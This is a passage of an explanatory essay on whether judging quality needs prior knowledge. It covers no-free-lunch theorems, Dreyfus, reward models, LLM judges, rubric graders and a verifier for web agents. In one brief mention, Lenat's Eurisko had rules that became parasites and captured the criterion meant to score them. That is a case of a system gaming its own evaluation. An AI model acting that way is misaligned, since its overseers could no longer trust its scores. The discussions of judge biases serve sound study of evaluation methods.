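Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, think that modern AI supports Simon's claim that a test and a generator are enough, but not his further claim that rules of thumb which people can state will guide the generator. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems in Lean, has a generator and a perfect test. Its preference for one step over another lies in the weights of a trained neural network, not in rules that anybody could write down. Chuma and colleagues conclude that the test has moved the tacit part of the work without removing it. This supports Polanyi, but it also suggests that a machine can have tacit knowledge in the limited sense of using information that it cannot state.

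### The no-free-lunch theorem

A mathematical argument for the need for prior knowledge starts with a search that has none. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) describes such a search. An unknown function f gives a value to each candidate in a finite set. The search looks up one value at a time, never looks at the same candidate twice, and may use what it has seen so far to choose the next candidate. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that if all possible functions are equally likely, all such searches do equally well on average.

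To see why, suppose three candidates, A, B and C, each have a value of 0 or 1, and we want to find a 1. Seven of the eight possible functions contain a 1. The table shows how many candidates each of two searches has to check.

| Values of A, B, C | Looks in the order A, B, C | Looks in the order C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
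| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 11 |

Both searches need 11/7 looks on average, or about 1.57, and no cleverer order can improve on this. Whichever candidate we try first, four of the seven functions have a 1 there. Whichever we try next, two of the remaining three functions have a 1 there, and the last function takes three looks. The total is always 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 11. A general formula gives the same answer. If exactly m of n candidates have the best value, and every arrangement is equally likely, a search needs

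(n + 1) / (m + 1)

looks on average. For n = 3 that is 2 looks for the three functions with a single 1, 4/3 for the three functions with two, and 1 for the last.

However, Everitt and colleagues cite a later theorem which shows that this result holds only if any two functions that contain the same values in a different arrangement are equally likely. Suppose we learn that the candidates stand in a row and that the good ones are always next to each other. This rules out the function with a 1 at A and C but not at B. A search that starts at either end then needs 10 looks in total over the six remaining functions, while one that starts in the middle needs 9. The assumption gives us this advantage without telling us which candidate is good, and it would fit a great many problems.

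In this setting the search gets the true value of everything it looks at, so it already has an evaluator. A related theorem about learning from examples is closer to the situation of a judge. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) considers a learner that sees the correct labels for some cases and has to predict the others. If all labellings are equally likely, its expected error is

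(|Y| − 1) / |Y|,

where |Y| is the number of possible labels. A judge that had studied a thousand board games labelled "great" or "dull" would be wrong about half of all new games, whatever its method. With a five-star scale it would be wrong about 80% of them. The same assumption has absurd consequences elsewhere. After a thousand years of blue skies, it makes a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one.

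François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, used the theorem in an essay against the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself far beyond human intelligence. Part of his argument has two premises.

1. No problem-solving algorithm can outperform chance across all possible problems.
2. A general intelligence would have to do so.

He concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that every intelligent system is specialised for certain problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who considered the theorem trivial and thought that using it to draw conclusions about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". Neither disputes the theorem, but both reject the premise that a general intelligence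 must cope with all possible problems, because real-world problems are not a random sample of them.

Yudkowsky's main example is a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next toss a probability of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

of coming up heads. After 150 heads and 75 tails, this is 151/227, or about two thirds. A forecaster who began by treating every sequence of tosses as equally likely would still say one half, even after a thousand heads in a row. Laplace's rule contains no information about which way the coin is biased, and it works for any bias.

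Laplace's rule would miss a strict alternation of heads and tails, which a person notices immediately. People can learn from more kinds of regular world, so their method is more general than the rule. Yudkowsky argues that people can walk on the Moon because past experience is still a guide to the future there. They and everything else would fail in a universe where it was not.

We can quantify how unusual a regular world is. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) cites the result that at most a fraction 2^(1−k) of all strings of a given length can be described in k fewer bits than the string itself. For k = 20, that is at most about one string in 524,000. Compressing an ordinary page of English saves far more than 20 bits. The paper argues that the learning problems people care about are also regular, and that neural networks happen to suit them.

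A preference for simplicity helps search less than it helps prediction. Everitt and colleagues replaced the assumption that all functions are equally likely with one in which a function's probability halves for every extra bit in its shortest description. Some searches then do better than others, but only to a limited extent, because some simple functions are very hard to search. Their example is a needle in a haystack, a function that is 1 for one candidate and 0 for all the others. With a million candidates, about 20 bits are enough to specify where the needle is. But if the needle is equally likely to be anywhere, any search has to check about 500,000 candidates on average, because a 0 gives no clue to where the 1 is. The average number of checks therefore has to grow in proportion to the number of candidates, although the researchers add that the constant of proportionality may be tiny.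 Searching for a good board game is probably easier than searching for a needle, since a small change to a good game often leaves a fairly good one.

The theorem shows that an evaluator must assume something about cases it has not seen, but not that the assumption must be specific to board games or any other field. A general preference for simple patterns can be enough to extend known verdicts to new cases, but it cannot supply the first verdicts or determine which features of a game to compare.

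### Dreyfus on relevance

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that choosing those features was the real obstacle. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), written for the RAND Corporation, gives the example of betting on a horse race. We usually consider the horse's age, past performance and jockey. But other facts occasionally decide the race, such as the horse being allergic to goldenrod or the jockey having just had a fight with the owner.

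1. In an open situation, there is no end to the facts that might matter.
2. A program that examines all of them one by one will never reach a verdict.
3. A program that leaves some out will sometimes miss the one that matters most.
4. People keep such facts at the edge of their attention and can notice them when they become important.

Dreyfus concluded that digital computers could not match human judgment outside formal domains. His first step, that a normally irrelevant fact can become relevant, is plausible. The colours of the pieces usually have no bearing on how good a board game is, but they matter if a player is colour-blind. People also go wrong when they miss a relevant fact, however, and a gambler who doesn't know that a horse is allergic to goldenrod loses the bet too. Dreyfus also allows that a machine restricted to the usual three facts about a horse might beat the average handicapper.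 His case therefore rests on the contrast between a program that has to work through a list of facts and a person who doesn't.

Dreyfus saw the same difficulty with goals. Which facts are relevant depends on what we want, and often we begin with only a vague sense that something is wrong. We discover what we needed when some action relieves that feeling. This situation is close to the definition of an open-ended task. A program that works out what matters needs a standard for doing so, and a second program that provides this standard needs a standard of its own. Dreyfus thought the regress would stop only where a programmer distinguished by hand what matters from what doesn't.

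The computer scientist Douglas Lenat made an early attempt to let a program set its own criteria. His program Eurisko used rules of thumb to revise its own rules of thumb, including those that judged what was worth pursuing. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) recounts that some of the rules became parasites that captured the criterion meant to score them. According to the paper, later open-ended systems still have no general way to invent their own criteria and confirm that those criteria are good.

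Supporters of machine learning reply to Dreyfus that nobody has to write the list. Training a neural network on many examples strengthens the influence of features that help it predict the right answer and weakens the influence of others. A language model was trained on a great deal of text about allergies, horses and quarrels, so it can connect goldenrod with a poor race although no programmer thought of the connection. It weighs everything in its input together, with no separate step for deciding whether to consider each fact.

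Games provide good evidence for this reply. Dreyfus listed chess and Go among the activities that require global intuition as well as calculation. He argued that a programmer who tries to define when a chess piece is in danger must take in more and more of the position, until the definition becomes circular. AlphaGo Zero did not need such definitions. As Yudkowsky notes, it started without human games or hand-made features and within three days taught itself to play Go far better than any person.

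Dreyfus had partly anticipated the reply. He wrote that people usually teach skills of this kind by example, and he quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who hoped for a computer "whose natural operation is in terms of patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". This describes neural networks fairly well, but they run on the digital computers that Dreyfus had ruled out.

His book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) put more weight on the body. In the preface, the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger summarises the view that people can "zero in" on what is relevant because their bodies have mastered their surroundings. Language models weaken this argument, since they have learned a lot about relevance from text alone.

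What models learn depends on what their training text records. If reviewers never mention that a game's cards are hard to shuffle, a model trained on reviews may not consider it. Models also differ in what they treat as relevant, as they did when researchers asked them how fun the 121 board games were. Dreyfus was wrong that a digital computer could not have a sense of relevance, but any given model's sense of relevance may still be poor.

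### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that evaluation needs prior knowledge can mean that an evaluator must know the form of the solution, make some assumption, or have experience in the field.

The claim about the solution's form is false, because we can check whether x = 12 solves an equation without already knowing the answer. Yudkowsky's reply gives an example without an equation. Someone in 1517 who was given the design of an air conditioner could not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because they would not know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure, but they would recognise the cool air it produced. An evaluator therefore needs no idea of the solution if it can observe the result and already knows what result it wants. Polanyi required only an inkling of the solution, which is a weaker claim, but his version of the paradox does not show that even an inkling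 is necessary.

An evaluator must make some assumption, but hardly anyone denies this. The no-free-lunch theorems prove it for unseen cases. A checker also contains information about good solutions, namely the rule it applies. Even Levin's universal search, the most general method described so far, meets this requirement because it has both a checker and a preference for short programs.

The disagreement is over whether an evaluator needs experience of the field. The person in 1517 needed to know some physics to judge the design on paper. AlphaGo Zero is a harder case because it started with no experience and gained its own by playing against itself. It could do this because the rules of Go determine who has won each game.

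Where the rules don't reach that far, a theorem suggests that examples are indispensable. In *Flood and Harvest*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) study a program that generates mathematics with the help of a perfect proof checker. The checker accepts every statement in F, the set of valid statements. The valuable statements form a smaller set H inside F. The program sees H only through a stream of examples, which stand for the existing literature, and it knows a collection of sets that H might be. Li, Han and colleagues ask whether the program can eventually generate all the valuable statements it has not been shown, and nothing else.

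Li and colleagues prove that the checker makes no difference to the answer. It can help the program identify F, but only the examples can distinguish between two possibilities for H that lie inside the same F. To show that a valid result can be trivial, they had a short script generate and verify an elaborate identity that involves π, the golden ratio and the Riemann zeta function but amounts to 1 + 1 = 2.

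A program can produce valuable mathematics without identifying it as valuable, if it is allowed to produce worthless mathematics too. Let α be the share of valuable statements that the literature reveals. In the hardest cases that Li and colleagues construct, a program that outputs only a finite number of trivial statements can cover at most α/2 of H. If it may keep producing trivial statements for ever, however rarely, the limit rises to 1 − α/2. When the literature reveals half of the valuable statements, the limit rises from a quarter to three quarters. This is a rather odd answer to Meno, because the program finds new valuable statements but somebody else has to separate them from the trivial ones.

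How much experience a program needs depends on what it assumes. The theorem about coverage assumes the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the order of the examples. Li and colleagues show that for one highly structured family of possibilities, a single well-chosen example is enough to identify the right H, and the program need not produce anything trivial. Their model also keeps H fixed from the beginning, so it describes a standard that is hidden from the program, but not one that people are still revising, as they do when they try to design a great board game.

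## The view that a judge can learn standards from human records

Many of the examples an evaluator would need already exist. Board game players rate games, review them, argue about the rules and explain why they stopped playing. Teachers, critics and referees have left similar records in other fields. Supporters of learned judges hold that a model trained on enough of this material can judge many kinds of work, even where nobody has stated a standard.

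Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue in *OMNI* that large models have already absorbed human ideas of what is interesting, because people naturally write about what interests or bores them. People can often recognise such qualities without being able to define them, which Polanyi would have called tacit knowledge. But supporters of learned judges think a person's verdicts carry information about the standard behind them, so a model may be able to learn from the verdicts what the person cannot put into words.

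A machine that only applied someone else's rubric would still be useful, because grading is slow and expensive. Judging something without a rubric, such as a new board game, is harder, but open-ended work requires it. Most of the strong evidence for learned judges comes from tasks with rubrics.

### Reward models

A reward model learns from people picking the better of two answers to the same question, or of two board games. Developers build it by replacing the part of a language model that predicts the next word with one that produces a single number, the score. They then train the model until its scores predict people's choices.

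The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If two games have the same score, each has a 50% chance of being the favourite. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring game a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

Suppose the model scores game A one point above game B, which means it predicts a 73% chance that a player will pick A. If the player picks A, training widens the gap slightly. If the player picks B, training narrows the gap, and the correction is about 2.7 times as strong. After many thousands of corrections, the model can score a game that nobody has compared with any other.

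The formula also lets the model combine comparisons. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the gaps add up to 2, so A should beat C 88% of the time. This works only if preferences fit on a single scale. When half of all players love long games and the other half hate them, a long game and a short one get equal scores, just as two games that nobody can tell apart would.

The scores are also only relative. Adding 10 to all of them leaves every prediction unchanged, so a reward model can pick the best of a hundred new games but cannot show whether that game is good. However, the people who make the comparisons do not have to write down a standard, which makes reward models the clearest case of learning a standard from verdicts.

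### LLM judges

Developers can also skip the special training and ask a language model for a verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of this method. It describes three kinds of prompt. In the first, the judge chooses the better of two answers to a question. In the second, it scores a single answer. The third adds a reference answer.

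Comparing every pair of candidates becomes impractical when there are many of them. A hundred board games, for example, make 4,950 pairs. Scoring each game separately takes only a hundred judgments, but single scores can miss small differences between two good answers, and they tend to shift more than comparisons do when developers replace the judge with another model.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" (2023) compared the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, with human verdicts from two sources. The first was a set of about 3,000 expert votes on chatbots' answers to 80 two-part questions, written for the study on subjects from mathematics to travel writing. The second was a website where visitors put questions to two anonymous chatbots and voted for the better answer. GPT-4 agreed with the human verdicts more than 80% of the time, about as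 often as people agreed with one another. The prompt for comparisons mentioned broad qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, but not how much each should count. GPT-4 must have got the weighting from its training, so this result supports the idea that models pick up standards nobody has spelled out for them.

The early judges also made mistakes that no careful person would make. Zheng and colleagues showed them pairs of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%. A simple remedy is to count a win only if the same answer wins in both positions. The researchers also padded 23 answers by repeating each answer's list in different words. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 rated the padded version higher 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. These models are more than three years old, but their failures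 show that a judge can agree with people on most ordinary cases while relying partly on the wrong features.

### Reference answers, rubrics and tools

Other judges receive more of the standard in their input. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, built one that compares a free-form answer with a reference answer written by an expert. They wanted to extend a training method that relies on automatic checking to subjects such as medicine, law and economics, where simple matching rules have limited use. In their exam data, only 60.3% of the mathematics problems had a single number or term as the answer, and the share was 45.4% for questions from many subjects.

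Their judge reads the question, the reference answer and the end of the candidate's response, and outputs 1 for a match or 0 for a mismatch. The researchers also use the probability that the judge gives to its output, so doubtful matches earn a score between 0 and 1. For example, an answer earns 0.9 if the judge outputs 1 with a probability of 0.9, and 0.2 if it outputs 0 with a probability of 0.8.

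To make a small judge, the researchers first trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer 40,000 of the questions and kept four of its attempts at each. A model about ten times larger marked all 160,000 attempts as matches or mismatches, so no person had to grade them. The researchers then trained the small judge on these marks.

The larger model's marks agreed closely with those of GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. Su and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

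κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two judges who agree on 90% of cases when chance alone would give 50% have a kappa of 0.8. The two models had a kappa above 0.86 in mathematics and above 0.88 in the other subjects. However, the models could share the same mistakes, and experts had already supplied every correct answer. The questions outside mathematics came from multiple-choice exams with the options removed, so correct answers could vary only in wording.

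Designing a board game has no reference answer, but somebody could write a rubric for judging the result. It might give 3 points if a losing player can still recover, 2 if the rules fit on a page and 1 if the game ends within an hour. A game that lets players recover and ends within an hour, but has long rules, then earns 4 of 6 points, or 0.67. Developers who train models on such scores call them rubric rewards. The judge only has to check whether the game meets each criterion, because the rubric's author has already decided what makes a game great.

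A model can also write the criteria. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a generalist reward model that writes principles suited to the question, critiques the answers against them, and then scores the answers. Running the model several times and combining the scores makes the result more reliable. Nobody has to prepare a rubric for each question, but DeepSeek still used known preferences and correct answers to train the model to write useful principles.

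Judges that look for evidence choose a check, run it, add the result to their findings, and then either choose another check or give a verdict. You et al. compared five of these judges with three that only reason about the answers they are given. On RM-Bench, a set of paired answers about chat, code, mathematics and safety, a judge that can run code scored 83.7%, compared with 73.9% for the best reasoning-only judge. The other four evidence-seeking judges scored between 50.2% and 66.9%, below all three reasoning-only judges. On JudgeBench, a set of harder pairs, the best reasoning-only judge scored 67.7% and the best evidence-seeking judge scored 66.7%. These tests may undervalue tools because they use fixed pairs of answers and often require no outside evidence.

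OpenAI may have a more powerful judge of this type, but the evidence for it comes from press reports. In 2025 journalists reported that the company had a "universal verifier", a language model that researches another model's answers using various sources and grades them. It reportedly extended training to fields where answers are hard to check. OpenAI had announced that an experimental model reached gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write proofs in ordinary language, and some commentators credited the verifier with this result. The journalists did not report how the verifier was trained or how often it agreed with people, so their reports are weak evidence that it could judge a board game. Success with proofs is also limited evidence, because mathematicians broadly agree on what makes a proof valid, even when it is hard to check.

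### Judges of interestingness

OMNI tests whether a language model can choose what is worth learning. Zhang and colleagues used it to train a software agent in Crafter, a simplified version of the video game Minecraft in which players gather materials and make tools. A common method chooses the agent's next task by learning progress, favouring tasks on which its success rate is changing. Like Schmidhuber's compression progress, this avoids both what the learner has mastered and what it cannot yet learn. But the agent can waste time on endless small variations, such as collecting six pieces of wood and then seven.

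The researchers asked GPT-3 which tasks were interesting. In the prompt, they described the game, listed what the agent could already do, gave examples of good choices, and said the goal was to learn "as many interestingly different skills as possible". When GPT-3 labelled a task boring, the program multiplied that task's selection weight by 0.001.

There were 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 that were impossible for the agent. The table gives the median results of ten runs. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

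| How the program chose tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| Learning progress and GPT-3 | 82 | 14 | 78% |

The agent learned more tasks of every kind with GPT-3, including more of the boring ones, presumably because skills carried over between tasks. GPT-4 had a similar effect in BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, where the number of tasks learned rose from 4 to 8. The results hardly changed when the researchers replaced the models' judgments with their own.

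In that last comparison, Zhang and colleagues had decided in advance that the 15 tasks were interesting and that numerical repeats of them were boring, so people had already fixed much of the standard. GPT-3 recovered this distinction, and it also helped when the boring tasks were combinations of interesting ones or reworded versions of them. This is evidence that GPT-3 could recognise redundancy, but that is only part of judging quality, since a new board game can be unlike all existing games and still not be worth playing.

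In a further experiment, set in a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 proposed the tasks itself, without a list prepared beforehand. The agent learned more tasks this way than when a program generated them at random. But most of the random tasks were too difficult for the agent, so GPT-4 may have helped by proposing easier tasks as well as more interesting ones.

In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), a language model also invents the surroundings. It describes a new task for a simulated robot, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments, then writes the code for the bridge and the reward. In a second check, a language model compares the task with the most similar ones in an archive and judges whether it is interesting, which the prompt explains with words like "novel", "surprising" and "worthwhile". The program discards tasks judged uninteresting. For the rest, it trains the robot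 and records the outcome, so that later tasks can build on what the robot has learned.

For comparison, the researchers removed both the requests for interesting tasks and the second check. The program then produced a less varied collection, and fewer tasks counted as solvable, suitably difficult and interesting. But a language model classified which tasks were interesting, and a system that uses one model to select interesting tasks will tend to do well when a similar model grades it.

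Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people whether the robot had completed its task, but not whether the task was interesting. Their answers matched OMNI-EPIC's in 72.7% of cases. Nobody had written a list of good tasks for OMNI-EPIC, so it comes closer than OMNI to open-ended judging, but there is also less evidence that people would agree with its judgments.

In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) evolve a population of small language models together with the tasks used to select them. A judge compares each new task with the three most similar old ones and decides whether it is novel enough to keep. They then tested the resulting models on standard benchmarks, counting a question as solved if any model in the group answered it correctly. Groups of eight beat a single larger model by about 10% on average, but they beat eight attempts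 by one ordinary small model by only about 2%. The tasks therefore helped somewhat, though the experiment does not show how much the judge contributed to the gain.

### An exam with two human graders

The best evidence that machines can match human graders comes from a university exam. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) studied a practical exam in computer vision taken by 570 students. Two people had graded each student independently on a 35-point scale, and their marks differed by 2.61 points on average. The study compared the grades from 171 combinations of models and prompts with the average of the two human marks. The best combination, which used Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had a mean error of 1.64 points.

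Comparing 1.64 with 2.61 flatters the machine, because averaging two people's marks cancels some of their errors. The researchers therefore also treated the machine as a third grader and computed, for each student,

d = ½(|AI − G₁| + |AI − G₂|) − |G₁ − G₂|,

where G₁ and G₂ are the human marks. If the people gave 20 and 26 and the machine gave 24, its average distance from them is 3, while they are 6 apart, so d is −3. A negative average means that the machine disagrees with the people less than they disagree with each other. For Gemini 3 Flash, the average was −0.54, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.71 to −0.36. GPT-5.5 was about as good as a human grader and Claude Opus 5 was worse.

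This test measures reliability, not correctness. In the example, any mark from 20 to 26 would have produced the same d. The teachers had also written down most of the standard. Each prompt included the question, a rubric, a reference solution, grading guidelines and a breakdown of the points. People still differed by 2.61 points, which suggests that this material left some room for judgment.

A small change to the prompt could make the grading much less accurate. The researchers added a preamble that asked for a harsh teaching assistant and included the sentence "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." Errors rose to at least 8 points for 14 of the 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and three of those 14 gave nearly everybody zero. Most of the increase in error came from the sentence about partial credit and another that asked for the lowest defensible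 score, while the word "harsh" made little difference. The leading closed models became stricter but kept grading. GPT-5.5's error rose from 2.43 to 4.43.

The researchers repeated the test on a machine-learning exam taken by 1,038 students. The same preamble made ten of the 17 open-weight models worse and improved the other seven. Those seven improved mostly because they had been too generous without it. A teacher who had tried the preamble only on this exam might have thought it was a good idea.

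Habibullah and colleagues then trained five small open-weight models on about 3,900 graded answers from the two exams. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. On students whose work was not in the training data, the mean error fell from 5.54 to 1.87 points on the computer vision exam, and from 7.95 to 3.41 on the machine-learning exam, which had a scale of about 65 points. All five models now graded at least as reliably as a person. The strict preamble and two similar ones changed their error by at most 0.32 points.

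This is what supporters of learned judges would predict. The training examples contained people's marks but no explanations, yet the models learned something from them that they had not learned from the rubric alone. Part of this was how generous the graders were, since the untrained models had been up to 9.5 points too generous or 5.9 too harsh on average. But some of it carried over to another course, as models trained only on the machine-learning exam cut their mean error on the computer vision exam from 5.54 to 3.57. Both exams came from one university and asked for code, so it is unclear how well the skill would transfer to other universities or other kinds of task.

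### Five ways to use a rubric

If written criteria help a judge, more detailed ones might help it further. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested this idea at the RAND Corporation with five designs.

- The single-rubric design gives the model the experts' rubric and asks for one score.
- Metaprompting has a model rewrite the rubric first, with clearer rules and examples.
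- The list-of-items design asks about each required element separately and adds up the answers.
- Criteria decomposition has a model split the rubric into smaller criteria, then sets their weights by computer.
- The last design uses DSPy, a program that searches for a better prompt by testing versions on artificial examples.

The researchers tried these designs on school essays, on answers and practical tasks in biology, and on chatbots' responses to harmful requests from a collection named HarmBench. Experts had already scored everything. The table shows the mean error of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, adjusted for the different scales, so 0.10 means an error of about a tenth of the scale. The researchers did not use every design on every task.

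| Design | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | Biology tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| List of items | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| DSPy | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

The experts' rubric usually worked best unchanged. Metaprompting did better only on the essays, by a tiny margin, and on the harmful requests it made the error more than four times as large. Dev and colleagues suspect that the extra detail added noise, and that DSPy adapted its prompts too closely to the artificial examples. The list of items seemed to help some smaller models with the biology answers, perhaps because these models struggle with many criteria at once.

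They also compared GPT-4.1 with a few non-experts who had the same rubrics. Three administrative assistants graded 47 essays, and three research assistants graded 48 biology answers. The model's error was 3 percentage points lower than theirs on the essays and 1.5 points lower on the biology answers, though the biology difference could be chance. By a rough estimate, the model cost less than a thousandth as much as the human graders.

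In this study, experts wrote the whole standard, and GPT-4.1 applied it well. When models rewrote or subdivided the standard, the grades mostly got worse. Newer models might do better, since the study used only inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025. But its results do not suggest that a model that can apply a good standard can also write one.

### A verifier for computer-use agents

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) had a model write a new rubric for every task. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* describes their judge for AI agents that operate a web browser, for example to buy a product or book a table. They call it the Universal Verifier, but it is unrelated to the one that journalists attributed to OpenAI.

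The judge starts by writing a rubric from the user's request, before it sees what the agent did, because earlier versions that wrote and scored the rubric together adapted the criteria to the agent's behaviour. The judge then rates how relevant every screenshot is to every criterion and examines the most relevant ones for each. It drops criteria that do not apply, such as one about what to buy if the organic blueberries have sold out. It also looks for side effects that no rubric would have covered, like an extra item in the shopping basket.

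The judge gives separate verdicts on the agent's work and on the result. The score for the work is the points earned divided by the points available on the criteria that apply. An agent that finds the right product but cannot get past a login page may earn full marks for its work, even though the user receives nothing.

Rosset and colleagues compared the verdicts on results with human labels for two sets of attempts. Their own experts labelled the 140 attempts in the first set, and an outside company labelled the 106 in the second.

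| Judge | Kappa, first set | Kappa, second set | Failures passed as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 0.31 | 0.13 | 45% and 60% |
| WebJudge | 0.44 | 0.26 | 22% and 40% |
| Universal Verifier | 0.64 | 0.58 | 1% and 8% |

On the second set, the human labellers agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57, so the new judge agreed with them about as well as they did among themselves. Giving the older judges the same underlying model, GPT-5.2, closed only part of the gap. The new judge also rejected about a third of the attempts that people counted as successes.

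Human labels are an imperfect standard here. When the outside labellers read the judge's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on results, nearly always from success to failure after the judge pointed out a mistake they had missed. Some may have deferred to a confident explanation, but a long series of screenshots is easy to misread, and the judge probably did catch real errors.

A model wrote the individual rubrics, but people had written down much of what counts as success. The first author spent three weeks developing about 2,000 lines of prompts and 3,000 lines of code. The team assumed, for instance, that users would forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6, but not for buying a warranty they had not asked for. They also had to stop the model from adding requirements that were not in the request. They estimated that better rubrics accounted for about half of the improvement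 in agreement during development.

Finally, the researchers deleted the prompts and asked an AI agent, Claude Code, to write new ones. The agent still had the code and a description of the main design principles, and it could measure each attempt against the human labels. In about a day it reached roughly 70% of the expert's quality, but its changes were cautious and it missed some of the ideas that had helped the expert most. When it started from the expert's finished prompts, it improved them, so it was better at refining an existing standard than at developing its own.

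## The view that quality has to be found out by trying

A judge trained on people's verdicts learns to recognise what people already value. David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think this is a serious limit. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that the reward should depend on what happens after the program acts, not on what an expert expects to happen.

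### The ceiling on human judgment

Suppose a program invents cake recipes. An expert could read each recipe and score it, or someone could bake the cake, eat it and report whether it was tasty. Silver and Sutton call the expert's score "prejudgement". They call the eater's report a grounded reward because, although it also comes from a person, it measures the result of following the recipe.

If the program finds a recipe that is better than the expert realises, the expert gives it a low score, and training steers the program away from it. The program can then satisfy the expert's taste but never improve on it. Silver and Sutton call this an "impenetrable ceiling" and think it usually applies when rewards come from prejudgement. They add that an AI system trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on answers from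 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past these ways of thinking by running experiments and revising their ideas.

A program can still start from human records. The theorem prover AlphaProof began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more using a proof checker.

### Learning to evaluate from results

A chess player makes dozens of moves before the game has a result, so a program that learns from results also needs some way to evaluate the positions in between. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton described in 1988, builds such an evaluator from outcomes alone. After each move, the program updates its estimate of the position that it has just left:

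V(s) ← V(s) + α · (r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)).

V(s) is the estimated value of the old position and V(s′) that of the new one. The reward for the move is r, which in chess is zero until the game ends. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and γ sets how much future rewards count compared with immediate ones. Suppose the old position has an estimated value of 0.5 and the new one 0.8. With r = 0, α = 0.1 and γ = 1, the old position's value rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.8 − 0.5) = 0.53.

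The program doesn't need anyone to supply the 0.8. For example, a short game might always pass through positions A, B and C and end in a win worth 1. The program starts with a value of 0 for every position, and α is 0.5.

| After game | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

The first win raises only the value of C. In the second game, B's value rises too, because B leads to C, which now looks promising. A's value rises in the third game. After enough games, the program can recognise a good position long before the end. Silver and Sutton credit this method with the first superhuman play in backgammon.

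AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, also learned its evaluations from results, but it compared its evaluation of each position directly with the final outcome of the game. A neural network estimated the outcome, scored as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and training reduced the squared difference between the estimate and the actual result. AlphaZero trained only on games against itself. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody had found successful rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn from databases of games, as AlphaGo first did, or from self-play. AlphaZero used the same design to learn Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

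AlphaZero learned to evaluate chess positions very well. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it examined about 80,000 positions a second, while its opponent Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, examined 70 million. AlphaZero still played better, so it must have been much better at choosing which positions to examine.

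A program can learn good moves from experience, without prior knowledge of them, but its programmers must still define a win. AlphaZero's programmers supplied that rule, as AlphaGo Zero's had. If they had reversed it in chess, so that the checkmated player won, the same program would have learned to value positions in which its own king was in danger.

This matters when the task is to design a board game rather than play one. AlphaZero could play a new game against itself thousands of times and show that the first player nearly always wins, or that most games take three hours. These facts are useful, but somebody has to decide whether they are faults.

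### Letting users choose the measurements

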